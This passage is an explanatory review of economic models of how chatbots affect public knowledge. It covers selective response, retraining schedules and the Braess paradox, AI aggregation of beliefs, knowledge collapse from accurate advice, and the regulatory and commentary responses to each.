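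If the company can use partial levels, even eleven levels (0, 10 percent, 20 percent and so on) give about 26 billion possible policies over ten rounds. Taitler and Ben-Porat avoid checking them all by using dynamic programming, which solves the last round first and works backwards.

The revenue the company can earn from any round onwards depends on earlier rounds only through the stock of data. The algorithm therefore divides the possible stocks into small steps and works backwards from the last round. For each stock in that round, it tries every response level on the list and records the most profitable one and its revenue. For each stock in an earlier round, it adds the revenue each level would earn in that round to the best revenue already recorded for the stock that level would leave, then records the level with the highest total. When it reaches round one, it starts from a stock of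 zero and reads off the best level for each round in turn.

Rounding the stock down to the nearest step introduces an error in each round. The limit on the slope of the accuracy function stops each error from growing in later rounds, because two slightly different stocks never drift further apart when the chatbot uses the same response level. Over *T* rounds, the resulting policy earns within ε*LT*² of the best policy on the list, where ε is the step size and *L* is the steepest slope of the revenue function. In the ten-round example, steps of 0.0001 would keep the error below 0.02 on revenue of about 2.5 and take roughly ten million calculations.

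A company or a regulator might also require total welfare to stay above some floor. The current stock of data is then no longer enough to determine the best policy from that point on, because two policies can reach the same stock after giving users different amounts of benefit. The policy that has earned the company less revenue so far may be the only one that can still meet the floor.

The second algorithm therefore keeps several candidates for each stock. It drops a candidate only if another is at least as good on both revenue and welfare and better on one. It then picks the candidate with the highest revenue among those that meet the welfare floor. Because of rounding, welfare can fall slightly below the floor, but smaller steps reduce the shortfall. Taitler and Ben-Porat's proof for this version covers only companies that value all rounds equally and policies built from a fixed list of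 levels.

To use either algorithm, a company needs to know how accuracy grows with data, how good the forum is and how sensitive users are. For a new topic, it would have to guess all three before it had any data.

### What a regulator can safely order

If the company has no reason to withhold answers that users would be better off finding elsewhere, a regulator could order it to withhold them for one round. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that the regulator knows the company's past response levels but not its future ones.

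They prove that such an order cannot reduce total welfare if two conditions hold. The value of a visit to the chatbot in the current round must be below the lower threshold. The company must also commit to answering nobody in any later round unless the value of a visit exceeds the upper threshold, *f* − 1.28/β.

The order raises welfare in the current round because it moves people to a forum better than the chatbot. In later rounds, users get *f* with or without the order if the chatbot doesn't answer. If it does answer, it is above the threshold, so the additional data raises welfare.

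For a chatbot that currently answers everyone, the first condition is stricter than necessary. Silence raises welfare in the current round whenever the chatbot's accuracy is below the forum's quality. In the three-round example, the thresholds are negative, so no chatbot could meet the condition, yet silence in round one helps. Under the logit rule, a chatbot that answers everyone is worse than the forum exactly when it has less than half of the users. A regulator could check that from user numbers alone if users had no other reason, such as price or speed, to prefer one over the other.

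The company's commitment guards against the harm from a chatbot that has improved but whose accuracy is still below the threshold. If the order applied only to round one of the ten-round example and the chatbot answered everyone afterwards, welfare would rise by 0.0033 in round one but fall by 0.00015 in round two, when accuracy is still too low. That loss is trivial, but a regulator who cannot see the company's plans does not know how many such rounds will follow.

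The guarantee also assumes that the order does not change the company's later response levels. With more data, the company might be able to gain a very high share, and it might then stay silent for longer to do so. As in the case with the poor forum, that could lower welfare even though the order itself was harmless.

The company's loss from the order is easier to bound. If the company keeps its later response levels the same, the chatbot's share in every later round is at least as large as it would have been without the order. Revenue never falls as the share rises, so the company loses at most the revenue it forgoes in the round of the order. This bound still holds if the company changes its later response levels, because it would change them only if it did at least as well.

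In the three-round example with proportional revenue, the company forgoes 0.27 in round one and recovers 0.08 later, for a net loss of 0.19. The limit is therefore not very tight here, but the regulator can calculate it without knowing anything about the future.

There is a limit on the company's gain as well. Let *p* be the share in the current round without the order and *p*′ the share with it. The order adds *p* − *p*′ to the stock of data, and this lead never grows. The chatbot's share in a later round never rises by more than the lead in data. If revenue rises by at most *L* per unit of share, and each round counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the later gains cannot exceed

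*L*(*p* − *p*′) · γ/(1 − γ)

Taitler and Ben-Porat point out that this bound is of little use to a regulator when γ is close to 1, because γ/(1 − γ) is then very large.

### Mistakes or tastes

Under logit choice, some people use the chatbot even when the forum is better. The welfare formula counts the whole difference in quality as their loss, as if their choice were a mistake. But a programmer may prefer the chatbot because it is faster or because she would rather not ask a basic question in public. Sending her to the forum then takes away something she values.

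Economists often derive logit choice from differences in taste. Each person's benefit from an option is its quality plus a personal amount, and everyone picks the option with the larger total. If the personal amounts follow a particular bell-like distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, with a spread proportional to 1/β, the fractions choosing each option are exactly those of the logit rule. The average benefit per person, on a scale where the forum alone is worth *f*, is then given by the log-sum formula:

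(1/β) · ln(e^(β*a*) + e^(β*f*))

If accuracy rises slightly, this average rises by σ times the increase. People who already use the chatbot gain, and those who switch lose nothing because they were almost indifferent between the two options. A better chatbot therefore never lowers current welfare, and the threshold at *f* − 1.28/β disappears.

Silence also looks worse by this measure. The log-sum is always larger than *f* because having two options is worth more than having one, even if the second is usually inferior. A silent round therefore always lowers users' welfare at the time, and only better answers later can make up for the loss.

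Under this measure, silence in round one of the three-round example lowers total welfare from 2.47 to 2.41, whereas under the previous measure it raised welfare from 1.50 to 1.74. In the ten-round example, where users are more sensitive to quality and have longer to benefit, the four silent rounds still raise welfare, but by 3.5 percent instead of 8 percent.

Some choices probably reflect taste and others mistakes. The log-sum equals the original welfare measure plus the average personal benefit people get from their choices, so one can adjust it to include only the part of that benefit that is real. In the three-round example, not answering in round one helps users as long as less than about 80 percent of the benefit is real.

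This doesn't change the results on data, user shares or revenue, because people make the same choices under either reading. All three outcomes remain possible. Users and the company both gain in the ten-round example with squared revenue. If revenue in that example is instead proportional to the share, users still gain but the company loses. In the case with the poor forum, the company gains and users lose much more than before, with welfare falling from 2.23 to 1.24.

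When welfare is measured by the log-sum, the case for a chatbot that never answers fails, because users would lose an option and get nothing in return. Never answering would reduce welfare even in the two constructed examples where it had multiplied welfare, by almost two in one and by more than fourteen in the other. Users in those examples choose almost regardless of quality, which counts as strong personal taste under the log-sum.

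The regulator's guarantee also fails. An order to withhold answers would harm users immediately, and the regulator cannot predict whether future answers would make up for that harm. The limit on the company's loss still holds.

The shares of users choosing the chatbot and the forum are not enough to determine which measure is right, because mistakes and tastes produce the same shares. Researchers could learn more by telling some users how often the chatbot is wrong about a new library. If many of them then moved to the forum, not knowing how accurate the chatbot was would explain part of their earlier choices. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that users already know the chatbot's accuracy, so any mistakes users make in their model would need another cause, such as habit or carelessness.

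## Models of how often a chatbot should be retrained

In the model of selective response, the company retrains before every round at no cost, and the forum stays equally useful however many people leave. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, April 2025) makes neither assumption. In its model, the company chooses the rounds in which it retrains, the chatbot's answers go out of date between retrainings, and the forum loses value as people leave.

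The title refers to a 1968 result by the German mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey longer. In the standard example, 4,000 drivers split evenly between two routes and each trip takes 65 minutes. Once a shortcut that takes almost no time to drive connects the routes, everyone uses it and each trip takes 80 minutes. Closing the shortcut would save every driver 15 minutes, but no driver can save time by avoiding it alone.

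The chatbot corresponds to the shortcut. Each programmer switches to the chatbot for her own benefit, but Taitler and Ben-Porat show that all users can end up worse off than they would be without it.

### A 20-round example

The paper's main example has 20 rounds. If the company trains the chatbot only in round 1, users are worse off after about round 6 than they would be with the forum alone. The company maximises revenue by training in rounds 1, 4, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 17, and this schedule leaves users better off than they would be with the forum alone.

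The gaps between training rounds are 3, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3, and the last version of the chatbot serves four rounds. The gaps are probably uneven because the best interval lies between two and three rounds, so the company has to mix the two. The last version serves longer because a new one would have too little time left to earn back its cost.

Taitler and Ben-Porat prove more generally that the most profitable schedule does not have to follow a regular cycle, so a company cannot rely on comparing fixed intervals to find it. If the company must train in the first round and can choose whether to train in each later round, there are 2^19 possible schedules over 20 rounds, or about 520,000, and each additional round doubles that number. The paper gives a method for finding a nearly optimal schedule without checking them all.

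### How users get stuck

A smaller example shows how a stale chatbot can keep its users. The rules and numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. A forum is worth 0.6 to each user when everybody uses it, and its value falls in proportion to the share of users who leave. The chatbot starts with accuracy 0.9 and loses 0.1 each round because the company never retrains it. Users follow the logit rule with sensitivity 10, and they judge the forum by its value in the previous round.

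| Round | Chatbot accuracy | Users choosing the chatbot | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 98% | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 84% | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0 | 5% | 0.54 |

From round five to round nine, every user gets less than the 0.6 that a full forum would provide. They stay with the chatbot because the forum is nearly empty. In round seven, the chatbot is right only 30 percent of the time, but the forum was worth about 0.01 in the round before.

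Users in this example eventually leave because the chatbot becomes useless. If its accuracy stopped falling at 0.3, about 93 percent of them would keep using it indefinitely, with an average benefit of 0.28. If everyone had started on the forum, only 7 percent would use the same chatbot, and the average benefit would be 0.54. To reach the better outcome, more than half of the users would have to be on the forum at the same time, and nobody has a reason to go back first.

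Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that users can be trapped in this way, but how easily this happens depends on how much value a forum loses as it empties. With the proportional rule, two stable outcomes are possible only if that loss, multiplied by users' sensitivity, is greater than 4, and in this example the product is 6. If old posts kept the empty forum's value at 0.4, the product would be 2, and only about 5 percent of users would stay with a chatbot of accuracy 0.3. Old posts would help the programmer with a new library less, since hardly any mention it.

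In the upvote experiment on Stack Overflow, attention from others made askers more likely to help. This supports the assumption that forums lose value when people leave, but it does not show how fast they lose it.

### Why the most profitable schedule can be harmful

If the forum kept its full value, the company would have a strong reason to retrain. In the small example, the chatbot without retraining would lose half its users by round four and 88 percent by round six. With the forum empty, it still has 98 percent of its users in round six, so the company loses almost no revenue by letting the answers become outdated.

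Suppose the company's revenue in each round equals its share of users, and it operates for eight rounds. If it trains only in round one, it earns 7.71 in total. It could not earn more than 7.95 under any schedule, because its share is 95 percent in round one and cannot exceed 100 percent in later rounds. Retraining therefore adds less than 0.24 to total revenue. If each training run costs more than that, which is about a quarter of the revenue from a round with a 100 percent share, the company profits most by training only in round one.

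That choice gives users a total benefit of 4.31, less than the 4.80 they would get from using only the forum for eight rounds. Retraining in round five would raise their total to 5.95 but add only 0.23 to revenue. A company that planned further ahead would have to retrain eventually, but it would have little reason to do so before users began to leave in round eight.

Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that such harmful cases exist in their model. In their 20-round example, the company's and users' interests are much closer, so whether harm occurs depends on costs and on how the forum declines. Neither example uses measured values for a real chatbot.

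### What a regulator has to establish

A regulator might want to ensure that users are at least as well off with the chatbot as without it. Taitler and Ben-Porat derive necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing this when the regulator lacks full information. Weaker conditions could allow a harmful chatbot, and stricter ones could rule out a harmless one.

The small example shows why such a guarantee takes more than counting users. The chatbot has 95 percent of them in round one, when it is very good, and again in round seven, when it is bad. To tell the two rounds apart, a regulator also needs to know what the forum was worth. Write *v* for the forum's value in the previous round, *p* for the user share and β for sensitivity. Under the logit rule, the chatbot's accuracy must be

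*v* + (1/β) · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

In round seven this gives 0.01 + 0.29, or 0.30. The regulator can then calculate the average benefit across the chatbot and the forum and compare it with the benefit from a full forum.

How often the company must retrain depends on whether the regulator looks at each round or at the total. If users must do at least as well as with the forum in every round, the company has to retrain every three rounds, because the average benefit is just below 0.6 in round four. If good rounds can make up for bad ones, retraining every six rounds is enough.

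The value of a full forum is probably the hardest quantity to measure, because nobody can observe it after most users have left. A regulator in 2026 could look at how quickly Stack Overflow users got good answers before ChatGPT, but those questions were about older software, and many were easy ones that a chatbot now handles.

### When the AI learns from opinions it has shaped

Frequent retraining helps users in these examples because it replaces stale answers with current ones. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If this AI updates too quickly, its designers cannot be confident that it will improve on what people would have learned from one another.

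The model builds on one that the American statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Each person starts with an estimate of an unknown quantity, such as how long it takes to move a program to a new library. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to, including their own group. If everyone's influence eventually reaches everyone else, all the estimates converge on a consensus.

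The consensus can still combine people's initial estimates poorly. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that these estimates are all equally reliable, so the best available answer is their simple average. They call the distance between this average and the consensus the learning gap.

Suppose one group of programmers is twice as large as another, and two people in the same group are five times as likely to be connected as two people from different groups. Members of the majority then put 91 percent of their weight on their own group, and members of the minority put 71 percent on theirs. If the majority starts with an estimate of 1 and the minority with 0, the groups' averages are 0.91 and 0.29 after one round, and both eventually settle at 0.76. The best answer is 0.67, the majority's share of the population. The majority has too much influence because its members hear mostly from one another.

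An AI now enters the network. It computes an average *m* of current beliefs, in which its designers decide how much weight each group gets. Its next output is

ρ · (previous output) + (1 − ρ) · *m*

where ρ is between 0 and 1. A low ρ means fast updating, because the output then depends mostly on what people believe now. People in turn mix the AI's output into their own estimates, and groups can differ in how heavily they rely on it.

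### Fast and slow updating with the same data

Suppose the AI gives the two groups weights of 67 and 33 percent, in line with their sizes. The table shows the majority's influence on the final consensus, calculated with the paper's formula. Ideally this influence would be 66.7 percent, and without the AI it is 75.9 percent.

| Weight people give the AI | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
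|---|---|---|
| Majority 10%, minority 50% | 76.8% | 71.0% |
| Majority 50%, minority 10% | 66.4% | 66.6% |

If the majority relies more on the AI, learning improves whether the AI is updated quickly or slowly. If the minority relies more on it, fast updating leaves the consensus slightly further from the ideal than it would be without AI. In that case, the majority mostly ignores the AI and hardly changes its views, while the minority listens to an AI summary made up largely of the majority's views.

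Slow updating helps in both cases because the AI keeps more of its first summary, which it made before the network distorted people's beliefs. Fast updating soon replaces that summary with beliefs that people have already repeated to one another and that the AI has influenced.

The designers could try to correct the problem by changing the weights, but the right weights depend on how much each group uses the AI. With fast updating, the majority's weight must be below 48 percent to guarantee an improvement in learning when the majority barely uses the AI. The weight must be above 62 percent when the majority relies on the AI almost entirely and the minority barely uses it, so no single weight works in both cases. With slow updating, any weight from 59 to 69 percent improves learning, however much each group relies on the AI.

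Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when ρ is above a threshold, a range of training weights improves learning across all the levels of reliance and separation between groups that they consider. No such range exists below the threshold, which their proof implies is at least 0.5.

In the two-group example, the threshold is about 0.69 if the designers know how separated the groups are. If they know only that people are between 5 and 41 times as likely to be connected within a group as across groups, it rises to about 0.98, meaning the AI would have to keep 98 percent of its previous output in each round. The theorem covers very divided populations. When one group is twice the size of the other, the upper end of the range must exceed 40. Acemoglu and colleagues note that this condition simplifies the proof and is not strictly necessary.

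The speed of retraining is a problem only because the designers do not know how people use the AI or who talks to whom. If they knew both exactly, they could find weights that improve learning at any speed. In the two-group example, weights that match the population always help if both groups rely on the AI equally.

Giving the minority more weight is not a reliable fix either. When both groups rely on the AI lightly and equally, giving the majority less than half the weight helps only if the groups are moderately separated. It overcorrects if they are well mixed, and if they are almost completely separate, too little information crosses between them to keep the AI's output in check. Under equal reliance, too much weight on the majority is always harmful. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, any weight above 80 percent is certain to do harm.

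### Several local systems or one global system

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global system with several local ones. Their model has two groups and two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one topic. A local system trains only on the beliefs of the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. The paper's examples of local systems include newspapers, professional bodies and AI models that specialise in one field.

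Local systems reduce the learning gap on both topics, even when they update quickly. Suppose that, in the two-group example, ρ is 0.1 and each informed group gives its local system a weight of 50 percent, while the other group gives it 10 percent. The informed group's influence then rises from 76 to 89 percent on the majority's topic and from 24 to 59 percent on the minority's.

A global system with one set of weights cannot match this. If it gives the majority 70 percent of the influence on both topics, the minority has only 30 percent on the topic it knows about. Under a global system, the uninformed groups' shares of influence on the two topics always add up to 100 percent. With local systems, they add up to 52 percent in this example (11 + 41), and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the total is always below 100. Replacing local systems with a global one therefore makes learning worse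 on at least one topic.

This result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, which others average in as if it were informed. On a real forum, many uninformed people would ask a question or stay silent. The second is that the global system uses the same weights for every topic. A single chatbot that relied on programmers' posts for programming and doctors' writing for medicine would avoid the problem, so the theorem is a stronger argument for choosing sources by topic than for building many separate chatbots.

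### Why the two models disagree about speed

The models make opposite assumptions about what new data contains. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's model, the world changes and retraining brings the chatbot up to date. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the quantity people want to know never changes, and nobody receives new evidence after the start. Later data consists only of beliefs that people and the AI have already influenced, so updating quickly has little benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues liken the effect to model collapse.

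Each model omits the main risk that the other includes. If the right answer changed and everyone knew it immediately, an AI with ρ at 0.9 would still have 35 percent of its old error after ten rounds. Retraining would not make a chatbot current if most new forum posts were copies of its outdated answers.

Which model fits better depends on the question. A programmer who runs her code and then posts that a fix works adds a fact that does not depend on what the chatbot told her. If the chatbot learns that fact late, other people have the same bug for longer. Whether a library is pleasant to use, or better than its rivals, is more a matter of opinion, and many people who write about it may have asked a chatbot first.

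The two kinds of speed also differ because the company in Taitler and Ben-Porat's model decides when to train, whereas ρ determines how much of the AI's old output survives each update. A company could retrain every month to pick up tested fixes and still, on matters of opinion, give most of the weight to what people wrote before they had chatbots.

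## Models of how accurate AI advice should be

Frequent retraining makes a chatbot's answers more accurate, but accurate answers also give people less reason to work things out for themselves. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how advice that helps each user can leave everyone worse off in the long run. The paper's model has different rules from the other one Acemoglu co-wrote, in which an AI learns from opinions it has shaped.

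The model distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's case. For a programmer, how a new library version handles errors is general knowledge, while which line of her code the new version broke is context-specific. When she traces a bug herself, she mainly wants to fix her own code, but she also learns a little about the library that others can use. AI advice tells her only about her own case. It saves her the effort, but as an external effect, other people lose the small contribution to general knowledge that her effort would have made.

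### Payoff, effort and public knowledge

The model measures knowledge by precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate. *X* is the precision of public general knowledge, and *Y* is the precision of a person's knowledge of her own case. An estimate with precision *X* is close enough to the truth with probability *G*(*X*) = 2Φ(√*X*) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 0 when people know nothing and approaches 1 as precision grows.

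A person who makes effort *e* has an expected payoff of

*w* · *G*(*X*) + (1 − *w*) · *G*(*X*) · *G*(*Y*) − *e*^α/α

Being right about general matters alone is worth *w*, and being right about both general matters and one's own case is worth 1. Being right only about one's own case is worth nothing, because a person who does not understand the library cannot use a tip about her code. The last term is the reduction in payoff from effort. Since α is greater than 1, each additional unit of effort reduces the payoff more than the one before.

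Her knowledge of her own case is *Y* = *s* + λ*e* + τ. Here *s* is what she knows at the start, λ*e* is what her effort adds, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. She chooses the effort at which

(1 − *w*) · λ · *G*(*X*) · *g*(*Y*) = *e*^(α−1)

where *g* is the slope of *G*. The left side is what a little more effort gains her, and the right side is what it costs. More public knowledge raises the gain, so it encourages effort. Better advice lowers the gain. If advice raises *Y* from 2 to 3, her chance of being right about her own case goes from 84 to 92 percent, and the return to further effort halves.

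Each round brings a new set of people, who inherit the public knowledge that earlier people left. If *E* is everyone's total effort and *k* is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, the next round's precision *X*′ follows from

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *kE*) + *S*

Effort adds to public knowledge, and then changes in the world, measured by *S*, make some of it outdated. If *S* were zero, public knowledge would never shrink, so a collapse can happen only in subjects that keep changing, such as software libraries.

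### Why the boundary is an elasticity of 4

A steady state is a level of public knowledge that stays the same from one round to the next. Zero is always a steady state, because without general knowledge nobody gains anything from effort. Whether public knowledge ends up at zero depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its return falls by 1 percent.

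Suppose public knowledge is already very low and then halves. Near zero, *G*(*X*) is proportional to the square root of *X*, so the return to effort falls by a factor of √2 and effort falls by a factor of 2^(ε/2). The amount of knowledge that goes out of date each round is about *SX*², so it falls to a quarter. If ε is 2, effort halves, so people add more knowledge than goes out of date and knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking. At ε = 4, effort and the amount that goes out of date both fall to a quarter, so the two effects balance.

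Below 4, public knowledge settles at the same positive level from any positive starting point. Above 4, it can settle at either zero or a high level, depending on which side of a tipping point it starts. More accurate advice lowers the high level and raises the tipping point until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, public knowledge falls to zero from any starting point, which Acemoglu and colleagues call complete collapse.

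The figure of 4 depends on how knowledge goes out of date. If a fixed fraction were lost each round, the loss would halve when the stock halved, and the boundary would be 2. In an extension of the model, the public contribution grows with *e*^β instead of *e*, which moves the boundary to 4/β, or 8 if β is one half.

### Why welfare rises and then falls

The numbers in the next example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The elasticity is 5, people need both kinds of knowledge (*w* = 0), and each person starts with a precision of 1 about her own case. One unit of effort adds one unit to that precision and lowers her payoff by 1/12. If everyone exerts one unit of effort, public precision rises by 100, and *S* is 0.25. The table shows the high steady state for each level of AI precision. Welfare is the average payoff after subtracting the loss from effort.

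| AI precision | Effort compared with no AI | Right about general matters | Right about own case | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 84% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 30% | 94% | 87% | 0.80 |
| 1.4 | 13% | 93% | 89% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1% | 80% | 92% | 0.73 |
| 2.1 | 0.5% | 73% | 92% | 0.67 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 0 |

Up to a precision of about 1.4, advice saves effort and improves decisions with little loss of general knowledge. Beyond that, extra precision adds little because people are already right about their own cases most of the time. Each further loss of general knowledge also does more harm. The collapse threshold is about 2.2, and just below it people are still right about general matters half the time.

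Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare peaks at a single level of advice precision, provided people start with at least a little knowledge of their own cases. That level can be zero, in which case any advice lowers long-run welfare. With an elasticity below 4, welfare does not collapse suddenly, but it still approaches zero as the precision of advice grows without limit.

The first people to get very accurate advice benefit from it. If AI precision jumps from 0 to 2.3 in the example, welfare rises from 0.72 to 0.88 in the first round, because people still have the general knowledge others built up. Welfare then falls to 0.80 in the second round and 0.71 in the fourth, slightly less than without AI, and declines slowly after that. Even if all effort stopped when the AI arrived, people would still be right about general matters 45 percent of the time after ten rounds and 16 percent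 after a hundred.

### Suppressing advice, then capping it

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who can make the AI's advice less precise by adding random noise. For elasticities above 4, they derive a two-phase policy. The regulator first suppresses all advice, so people have to learn for themselves, until public knowledge is above the tipping point. After that, the regulator allows advice but permanently caps its precision at the level that maximizes welfare. If the AI is already less precise than the cap, the second phase needs no restriction.

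They prove that no other policy that eventually settles on a fixed cap gives higher average welfare in the long run. The result requires that enough public knowledge remains for it to recover without AI.

In the example, if very accurate advice has reduced the chance of being right about general matters to 16 percent, full suppression raises it to 59 percent after one round and 95 percent after two. If the regulator instead imposes the cap of 1.4 immediately, recovery takes more than 15 rounds. Both policies are equally good on the paper's measure, because the delay doesn't affect a long-run average. Suppression is necessary only if the chance has fallen below about 2 percent.

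Recovery is this quick because people in the model can learn as well as before once advice stops. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, discusses evidence that relying on AI can make it harder for people to acquire skills and cause existing skills to decay, although the risk depends on how people use it. Programmers who had never learned to trace a bug would need longer to rebuild what was lost.

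### How this differs from selective response

Both this policy and selective response limit help now so that people produce knowledge for later. In the model by Taitler and Ben-Porat, the company chooses to withhold answers when better data will bring in enough users to increase its revenue. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the regulator imposes the restriction to correct an external effect. Nobody earns money from advice in this model, so it cannot show what the restriction would cost a company.

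The restriction can be temporary in Taitler and Ben-Porat's model because the stock of data never shrinks, so a company can start answering everyone once its chatbot is good enough. In the other model, public knowledge keeps going out of date, so the cap has to be permanent to keep people learning.

Under selective response, users the chatbot refuses to answer turn to a forum, which may serve them better. The company gives up revenue in the meantime. Under the regulator's policy, people who live through the suppression have to work harder and make worse decisions. They live for only one round, so all the later benefit goes to other people.

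The two models also make different assumptions about the AI. Taitler and Ben-Porat's chatbot cannot improve without new human data, whereas the other model holds the precision of AI advice fixed even after general knowledge has disappeared. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) appraise that other model in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* and name worsening AI recommendations as its most distinctive prediction. But that prediction comes from their own simplified version of the model, so a finding that AI advice stayed accurate would not refute the original.

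Kallel and El Louadi argue more convincingly that a cap is politically unrealistic. No developer wants to be the only one to make its product worse, and a general cap would need international agreement on how to measure accuracy. They think rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, would be more practical. Another option is to change the price of AI instead of its accuracy. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), which models how AI-generated data affects later AI, recommends taxing AI in a competitive market but subsidizing it in a concentrated one.

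### When a cap would make decisions worse

Less accurate advice is not always safer, even when only one person's knowledge is involved. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies someone who receives AI advice, decides how much further information to pay for, and then acts.

In one of their examples, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment has a value of 3 for the 10 percent of patients who are severely ill, 1 for the 30 percent at low risk, and -3 for the remaining 60 percent, whom it harms. Under their formula for the cost of information, a doctor without AI tests enough to achieve an average benefit of 0.36 per patient.

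If an AI now identifies every severely ill patient, the doctor treats those patients, but testing the others is no longer worth the cost. The low-risk patients who would have benefited from treatment go untreated, and the average benefit falls to 0.30. However, the doctor's payoff after the cost of testing rises from 0.12 to 0.30.

Chen and colleagues prove that advice cannot be harmful when there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy. They show that when harmful advice is possible, advice can become steadily more informative in a way that makes decisions first worse and then better. This is the reverse of the pattern in the knowledge-collapse model, and a cap on accuracy could keep advice at the stage where it does the most harm.

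### Sharing knowledge more widely

Better pooling of what people learn has no such drawback in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. They divide the population into groups whose members share general knowledge only with each other, and prove that larger groups always raise welfare in the high steady state. In a larger group, each person's effort helps more people, and the additional shared knowledge makes further effort more worthwhile.

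Pooling can delay a collapse but gives little protection if advice keeps getting more accurate. In the example, the collapse threshold is 2.2, and it would be 1.5 if the group were a tenth of the size. The paper proves that for large groups the threshold grows only with the logarithm of group size. The best precision grows at the same rate and stays below the threshold, approaching 1/α of it, which is 83 percent in the example, where α is 1.2.

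AI could also improve pooling, for instance by making scattered explanations easier to find. Acemoglu and colleagues model this by letting the size of the group grow exponentially with AI precision. They find that public knowledge still disappears as precision rises without bound, unless the group grows fast enough. With an elasticity of 5, the group would have to become about twelve times as large with each additional unit of precision.

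Several commentators prefer pooling to a cap. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer (2026) argues that markets reward private predictions much more than the work of checking and sharing knowledge, and wants universities, public agencies and other bodies to do that work. Kallel and El Louadi make a similar case and point out that one country or profession can build such institutions without waiting for the rest.

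### Knowledge that does not depend on people's incentives

Acemoglu and colleagues also examine synthetic data, meaning data that AI generates without human effort. They add a fixed amount *m* to public knowledge in every round:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *kE* + *m*) + *S*

Zero public knowledge is then no longer a steady state, because knowledge grows even if nobody makes any effort. The worst outcome is a low but positive level, which more accurate advice still lowers by discouraging people from learning.

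The added amount, *m*, can be small. In the example, an *m* of 0.1 keeps people right about general matters at least 56 percent of the time, however accurate the advice. Without AI, people contribute about 99 units each round, roughly a thousand times as much. Keeping people right about general matters 90 percent of the time without any human effort would take an *m* of about 6.

*Your LLM needs a grandmother* (Robbins, 2026) uses the same term to represent older people. In the original model, everyone lives for one round and learns only to solve their own problem. Robbins objects that real societies have experienced people whose main work is to teach and maintain standards, and compares them to grandmothers in evolutionary anthropology, who help raise and teach the young. Accurate advice does not remove experienced people's reason to do this work, so zero is no longer a steady state.

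The mathematics supports Robbins, and the example suggests that even a small group could prevent a complete collapse. But the older people in this argument were once beginners themselves. If accurate advice keeps today's beginners from learning, few experts may replace them when they retire, and *m* would shrink after a generation.

### People who learn for its own sake

The blog essay *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge* objects that people also learn out of curiosity, ambition, play and pride in a craft, motives that the model leaves out. Adding them to the model as a constant reward per unit of effort would show how much public knowledge they sustain.

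If the reward from curiosity equals a quarter of the return that effort had before AI, people in the example remain right about general matters at least 55 percent of the time. If it equals a tenth, that minimum falls to 20 percent. With an elasticity of 5, a tenth of the original return supports a hundred-thousandth of the original effort. Curiosity therefore protects least where effort is most elastic, which is also where the danger of collapse is greatest.

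Curiosity may change too. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) builds on the idea that learning can raise new questions faster than it answers old ones, which would keep people interested. It also allows repeated low-effort experience to change how much weight people give to effort, so relying on AI could weaken curiosity itself. People who satisfy their curiosity in a private chat add nothing to public knowledge unless they share what they learn.

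### How elastic effort really is

An elasticity above 4 means that a 10 percent fall in the return to learning cuts effort by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity for any occupation, and the results in the example depend heavily on it. If the elasticity is 1 instead of 5, and costs are adjusted so that effort without AI is the same in both cases, advice with a precision of 2.3 still cuts effort by about two thirds, but people remain right about general matters 94 percent of the time. Welfare then rises from 0.75 to 0.88, whereas with an elasticity of 5 it eventually falls to zero.

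Kallel and El Louadi expect large differences between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, legal liability and reputations that keep them learning, while people who learn only to get a task done may stop quickly. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary of the model it published, also treats mandatory training as a protection. Unpaid volunteers who answer questions on forums have no such obligation.

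Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the response by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times. Researchers would count public contributions, such as documentation and shared solutions, and separately record how many people stop contributing altogether. They would also have to check whether explanations had moved to internal wikis or private chats, since the fall in Stack Overflow posts doesn't rule this out. Public knowledge could even grow if people used the time they saved to solve harder problems and publish the solutions.

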